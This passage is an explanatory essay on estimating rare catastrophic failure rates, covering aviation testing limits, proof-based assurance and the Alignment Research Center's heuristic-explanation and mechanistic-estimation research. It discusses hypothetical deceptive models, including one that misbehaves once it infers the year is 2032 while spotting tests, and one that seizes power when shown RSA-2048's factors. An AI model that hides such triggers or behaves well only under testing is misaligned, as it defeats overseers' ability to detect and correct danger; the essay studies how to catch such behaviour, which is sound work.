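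Harm can also build up from steps that are harmless one at a time. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets a patient recovering from surgery press a button for more morphine. One dose relieves pain, but too many in a short time can kill. Checking each dose separately would allow them all, so the gate has to store the recent doses and refuse any that would take the total over a limit. This gate is still a short program, and a proof of it covers every way the patient could press the button. But the method depends on having a total to check, and there is none for dangerous advice spread over a hundred innocent-looking answers.

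## How well can the chance of a dangerous output be estimated without a proof?

If nobody can prove a program safe and no gate can recognise its dangerous outputs, people can still estimate how often those outputs will occur. Usually they run the program many times and count the failures. This works well for common failures but badly for rare ones, so some researchers try to calculate small probabilities from the program's structure instead.

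### What failure-free tests show

Suppose each test has the same chance p of producing LAUNCH, and N independent tests all end in WAIT. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any higher failure rate, a clean result would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore call 3/N the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Three thousand clean tests put this limit at one in a thousand.

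The aircraft industry's usual target for catastrophic failures is far lower, 10^−9 per hour of flight. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains where this number comes from. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, fly about 10^7 hours. If the type has a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and none should happen in the life of the fleet, each must happen less than about once in 10^9 hours.

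By the 3/N rule, testing for a failure rate of 10^−9 per hour would take 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Rushby cites a calculation by Ricky Butler and George Finelli that gives 114,000 years, or about 10^9 hours, but a run of that length without a failure would rule out a rate of 10^−9 with only 63% confidence. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly argued in 1993 that someone who knows only that a system has run for t hours without failing can give it about an even chance of running for another t hours.

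Rushby considers testing feasible for failure rates down to about 10^−4. If several teams write the program separately and the versions vote, multiplying their failure rates doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often they all fail together, because experiments have shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Three versions that each fail once in a thousand uses would all fail together once in 10^9 uses only if their failures were independent.

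A program that answers one input at a time is easier to test. At a billion tests a second, an hour of testing gives 3.6 × 10^12 results, and if none is dangerous, the upper limit on the chance of a dangerous output is below 10^−12. But this limit applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as the test inputs. If engineers had tested the Thule radar's software on simulated skies without a moon, no number of tests would have revealed the false alarm that the moon caused.

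*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk about ARC's work, describes a hypothetical AI model that tries to infer the current year from its input. The model behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032, and then does something catastrophic. Testers could give it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies and infer that it is being tested. Catastrophe would then be very unlikely in the tests but almost certain in 2032.

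### How a proof can support a probability

Rushby describes a way to connect proofs with failure rates, which Littlewood had introduced about a decade earlier. Software is perfect if it never fails, however long people use it. This is stronger than being correct, because a correct program may meet a mistaken specification. Since perfect software never fails,

P(fails) = P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect) ≤ P(imperfect).

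An assessor who is 99.9% sure that a program is perfect should therefore put the chance that it ever fails at no more than one in a thousand. By contrast, a program with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each use will almost certainly fail within 10,000 uses.

The idea is particularly useful for a complicated program behind a gate. Suppose tests show that the program wrongly orders a launch at most once in 10,000 messages, and an assessor puts the chance that the gate is imperfect at one in 100,000. The chance that a given message causes a wrongful launch is then at most

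10^−4 × 10^−5 = 10^−9.

We cannot multiply the failure rates of the program and the gate in this way, because a confusing message might make both fail. But whether the gate is perfect is settled before any message arrives. Given the two probabilities, learning that the gate is imperfect does not change the chance that the program will fail on the next message.

The assessor's beliefs about the two numbers may still be linked, for example because the designers of both parts might have misunderstood the same requirement. If the assessor gives such a shared mistake a one-in-a-million chance, that chance makes up almost all of the total, because the product is only 10^−9.

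The figure of one in 100,000 for the gate is also a judgement. Confirming it by experience would take about 300,000 comparable gates, all without a fault. A proof is a good reason for a low figure, but the assessor also has to allow for a wrong specification, a faulty checker and errors elsewhere in the trusted base. Rushby notes that the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems seems to be software built to the wrong requirements. The errors found in SP1's theorems and Lean's kernel in 2025 and 2026 are also reasons not to set the figure too low.

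### Heuristic explanations

Rushby's approach still needs a proof of at least one part. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the behaviour of large neural networks without any proof. A proof has to bound every possible interaction between a network's parts. ARC instead assumes that the parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation, and makes its best guess on that basis. It calls an argument that supports such a guess a heuristic explanation.

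Suppose a program launches exactly when two conditions, A and B, are both true, and each is true for one input in a thousand. If we know of no connection between them, our best guess is that one input in a million causes a launch. If we then learn that A is true whenever B is, we revise the guess to one in a thousand. A valid proof never needs this kind of revision. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching for structure thoroughly enough to find every important relation.

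To judge such explanations, ARC proposes a method called surprise accounting. It measures surprise in bits, so that an event with a chance of 2^−n counts as n bits, the same as n coin tosses that all come up heads. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first part counts how many details in the explanation fit for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation.

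ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. Its two halves read the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. There are 2^8 = 256 possible combinations of input values. If we know nothing about the circuit, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so finding that all 256 are TRUE has a surprise of 256 bits.

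Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. Where the eight inputs enter, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate, while further in, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so noticing this takes 15 more bits.

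The two halves therefore start with opposite values. Suppose we haven't yet noticed any pattern in the AND and OR gates. If both inputs to a gate are the same, the gate outputs that value whether it is an AND or an OR. If they differ, the output depends only on the type of gate. Only the first case preserves the opposition between the halves, so the correlation between them goes from −1 to −½, −¼ and finally −⅛ over three layers of gates. This raises the estimated chance that the final gate outputs TRUE from 75% to 78.125%.

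Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this takes seven bits. We now see that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one half always outputs TRUE, and so does the final OR gate.

| What we have noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
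| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The complete explanation is also a proof, while the two before it are only estimates. The third row is barely better than the second, even though the final explanation depended on noticing the NOT gates. An automatic search that kept only large improvements might therefore have stopped too soon.

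ARC also proposes a test for when to stop looking for a better explanation. If the total surprise matches the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better one. The circuit's designer had chosen the top half at random and then made the bottom half its exact opposite, so no further pattern was likely. Applying this test to a trained network would require measuring how much selection occurred during its training.

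### Why structure helps with rare events

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how an explanation could reveal a danger too rare to find by testing. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then

10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18.

Finding even one such catastrophe by random testing would take about 10^18 runs. If we can test each condition separately, about a million runs for each, or three million in total, are enough for a rough estimate, though a million runs have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million event altogether. Measuring each condition's frequency to within about 10% would take about 100 million runs per condition, which is still far fewer than 10^18.

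The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If a single sensor fault makes all three true at once, the chance of catastrophe could be as high as 10^−6, a trillion times the estimate.

Hilton suggests that the same approach could work on the model that starts misbehaving in 2032. Suppose three of its neurons each respond to a different clue to the date, such as who is president, and the model misbehaves only if all three are active. Testers could randomise the details they don't know instead of inventing a perfectly convincing newspaper from 2032, and the estimation method could then detect that all three neurons might be active at once. Developers would use the estimate in training to remove the danger.

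### Tests on small language models

ARC first tested such methods on language models in 2024. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton) describes attempts to estimate how often a model would choose a particular word fragment, such as "tree", as the most likely next one. According to Hilton's talk, the models had one to four layers and roughly a million parameters, and the inputs were strings of independently chosen fragments. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The probabilities being estimated were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The researchers found the true values by running the models about a billion times.

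The best method based on the models' internal structure used the list of numbers that a model computes just before it scores each possible next fragment. It split each list into a part that pushed towards the target fragment and a part that contained everything else, then combined the first part from each run with the second part from every other run. A thousand runs thus gave a million artificial examples, and sorting avoided the need to go through them one by one.

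This method was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling, which chooses inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the choice. If an input appears 50 times as often in the tests as in normal use, it counts for one-fiftieth as much. Wu and Hilton's versions used the slopes of the model's output to find promising inputs. Slopes would not help find a trigger hidden behind a hash function, because inputs close to the trigger look no different from any others.

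*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies a weakness in ARC's method. The method transforms the numbers so that they are uncorrelated, splits them into two parts, and treats the parts as independent. But uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, x and x² have zero correlation even though x determines x². Recombining them as if they were independent would produce impossible pairs such as x = 0, x² = 1. In a language model, such pairs can make the estimate too high or too low.

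### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more exact goal, the matching sampling principle. For any kind of network, there should be a way to estimate the average output by reasoning from the network's structure, at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same amount of time.

Write M for the design of the network, θ for its parameters and x for a random input. For a safety problem, the output could be 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so that its average is the probability of catastrophe. Let π be an explanation of the network that is no longer than θ, up to a constant factor, and let ε set the accuracy. The estimate G has to satisfy

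(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M_θ(x)].

E is the average over all inputs, and Var is the variance, a measure of how much the output varies. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs, and G may take about as long as those runs.

As written, an explanation could satisfy this condition by simply stating the answer. ARC therefore divides the input into a context c and a remaining part x. G receives a randomly chosen c and has to estimate the average over x, and its errors are averaged over all contexts:

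E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

A short explanation can't list the network's answer for every context because there are far too many, so it has to describe something about how the network works.

The estimate must also be "mechanistic", a word that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not formally defined. Roughly, it means never assuming that untested inputs behave like the tested ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2^30, each labelled +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 10,000 random numbers and their labels add up to 120. Ordinary sampling estimates the average label as 120/10,000, or 0.012. The mechanistic estimate treats the unchecked labels as adding up to zero, which gives 120/2^30, or about 10^−7. This is much more accurate here,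 because the true average is very close to zero. But if nearly all the labels had been +1, the mechanistic estimate would have stayed badly wrong until someone supplied an explanation for the pattern.

ARC believes that an explanation always exists, a form of the no-coincidence principle. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits ought to output 1 half the time, but does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 random runs are enough to detect the difference. ARC argues that a difference this large must have a cause. Several gates might reuse the same inputs, which the explanation can include. Or only ten of the input bits might matter, and the 1,024 combinations of those bits happen to give slightly too few 1s. The explanation then only has to list the ten bits, and G can check the combinations.

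If G has time to check only 512 of the 1,024 combinations, it will do only slightly better than sampling. ARC therefore claims only that, in general, such methods can match sampling, but it expects much larger gains for trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its text reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's parameters were scrambled like this, finding an explanation by studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants a second algorithm to run alongside training and build the explanation step by step as the network acquires structure. It hopes this would take no more computation than the training itself, which would roughly double the total.

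### The result on random networks

ARC has achieved its goal for one simple class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each neuron receives signals from every neuron in the previous layer. The weights are random and the inputs follow a standard bell curve.

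For a single neuron, one can find the average output without running the network. If z follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives the average of ReLU(z) as exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it by averaging 10,000 random values of ReLU(z) typically gives an error of about 0.006.

Each neuron in a network adds up weighted signals from many others. If the weights are random, these sums nearly follow a bell curve. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the average and variance of every neuron in the next layer, and the correlations between neurons. It also tracks higher-order quantities called cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. It repeats this for each layer until it reaches the output.

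Wu and colleagues proved that the method beats sampling if the network is wide enough. With n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε, while their fastest method takes time proportional to n/ε². The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and ε no larger than about 1/n. It is also about the average error over random choices of weights, so the estimate could still be badly wrong for a few unusual networks.

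In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions of the method beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. The advantage was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers, but with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimised their code.

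To test their method on rare events, Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that it output 1 if a neuron's input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. They allowed the method about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. Sampling is nearly useless for probabilities well below one in 5,700, because most sets of 5,695 runs contain no such event. For probabilities around 100 times lower, or about one in 570,000, the new method had a typical error of less than 30%. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below one in 5,700.

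These estimates could also help train safer networks. Ordinary training cannot correct a dangerous output that never appears in its examples. If developers could calculate the chance of that output directly from the weights, they could train the network to reduce it without ever seeing the output. As a first test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

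However, the method works well only on networks that have not been trained. Training can create precise relations among many neurons, like those among the three neurons that check for the year 2032, and the method leaves out most of these relations. ARC compares its result to the first case in a proof by induction. The remaining step is to update the estimate after each small change that training makes to the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

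*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, another 2026 update, describes methods that compete with sampling on some other random problems, such as estimating the number of solutions to a random 3-SAT formula or the permanent of a random table of numbers. As with the neural networks, the methods rely on the problems being random.

ARC also started a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* set the first task at 256 neurons per layer and eight hidden layers. ARC's own methods break down as networks get deeper, and it hopes contestants will find improvements. The rules allow any method, but ARC expects the best to avoid sampling entirely. One entry, skye_nygaard's (2026) *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box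 Activation Estimation*, used the same carefully spaced set of inputs for every network, along with a faster way of multiplying tables of numbers. It scored 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling, which suggests that well-chosen test inputs are still competitive.

### Objections to ARC's approach

David Matolcsi worked on this research at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, and left sceptical that it would succeed. One of his objections, in *Low Probability Estimation*, concerns correlations in real inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each of these extremes appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If they are independent, the chance of all three occurring together is 8 × 10^−12. But very unkind prompts may tend to be untrue. If the three always occurred together, the chance would be 2 × 10^−4, or 25 million times higher.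 The model's weights might contain no information about this correlation, because it depends on the people who write the prompts.

According to Matolcsi, ARC's answer is that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows" about its inputs. A model that plans to misbehave on a certain signal must have some expectation of receiving it, and ARC would try to extract that expectation. Matolcsi never found out exactly what "knows" means here. He also points out that if the expectation exists only while the model is planning, extracting it is a different problem from estimating how often something happens across many inputs. This is a serious gap, because even if ARC's approach helped to catch a scheming model, it would not produce a reliable failure rate for ordinary use.

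ARC's 2026 overview answers part of the objection better. ARC accepts that people must learn about the real world from samples, since no analysis of a network can reveal how often users ask for help with homework. Unlike the network, which training may have shaped to look safe, the world's statistics have not been shaped to deceive the network's developers. ARC would therefore use samples to learn about the inputs, and reason from structure only about the network. This doesn't solve the problem of rare combinations of inputs that no sample contains.

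Matolcsi also doubts that anyone could estimate the chance of complicated outputs. His example is the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". An enormous number of different stories could end that way, and he sees no way to add up their probabilities. Importance sampling might find some of these stories, but nobody could be sure that it had found the most likely ones.

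His most troubling example, which comes from ARC's founder Paul Christiano, involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A model might behave well until someone shows it those two primes, then try to seize power. A random guess has a chance of less than 10^−300 of being one of them, so even a perfect estimate of the chance of catastrophe on random inputs would be almost zero, too small for training to reduce noticeably. But once anyone factors the number and gives the model the primes, the catastrophe is certain.

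Hilton's talk suggests a partial reply. We could describe a distribution by a condition, such as "all inputs that hash to a long string of zeros", instead of by a way of producing samples. An estimation method might then reason about these inputs even though nobody can find an example. For RSA-2048, the condition would be that the input contains the number's two prime factors. But someone has to think of the condition first, or find it by examining the network. Matolcsi knew of no solution for triggers that nobody suspects.

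In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi asks which facts about a network need an explanation. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data, and nothing inside the model explains why they did. But if ARC accepts such facts without an explanation, it might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", which a deceptive model would make true during testing.

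An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that depends only on computation, such as how much a chess program's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen. Only facts about the outside data may go unexplained, and ARC prefers the simplest facts that account for the model's performance. One simple fact of this kind is that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that "this model always behaves well" would not qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. This is a reasonable rule for what may go unexplained, though ARC had not yet tested it on a trained model.

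A more basic objection is that a heuristic estimate can be wrong even if every calculation in it is right. Before the pattern of AND and OR gates in ARC's circuit was noticed, the best explanation put the chance of outputting TRUE at 78%, but the circuit always outputs TRUE. Similarly, an unnoticed relation could make a dangerous output likely even when its estimated chance is 10^−18. A proof can also rest on a false assumption, but its assumptions are written down, so people can check them. The assumptions of a heuristic explanation are harder to check, because it treats countless possible relations as absent without listing them.

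ARC accepts that its estimates can fail in this way. It argues that every failure has a cause that a better explanation could include, and that watching the training would reveal the cause. There is little evidence yet for either claim in trained networks. ARC says in its 2026 overview that it doesn't fully understand how to identify a network's structure and use it to correct an estimate in even one interesting case. It considers success on simple examples a major step forward, and says continued failure would be "a huge red flag".
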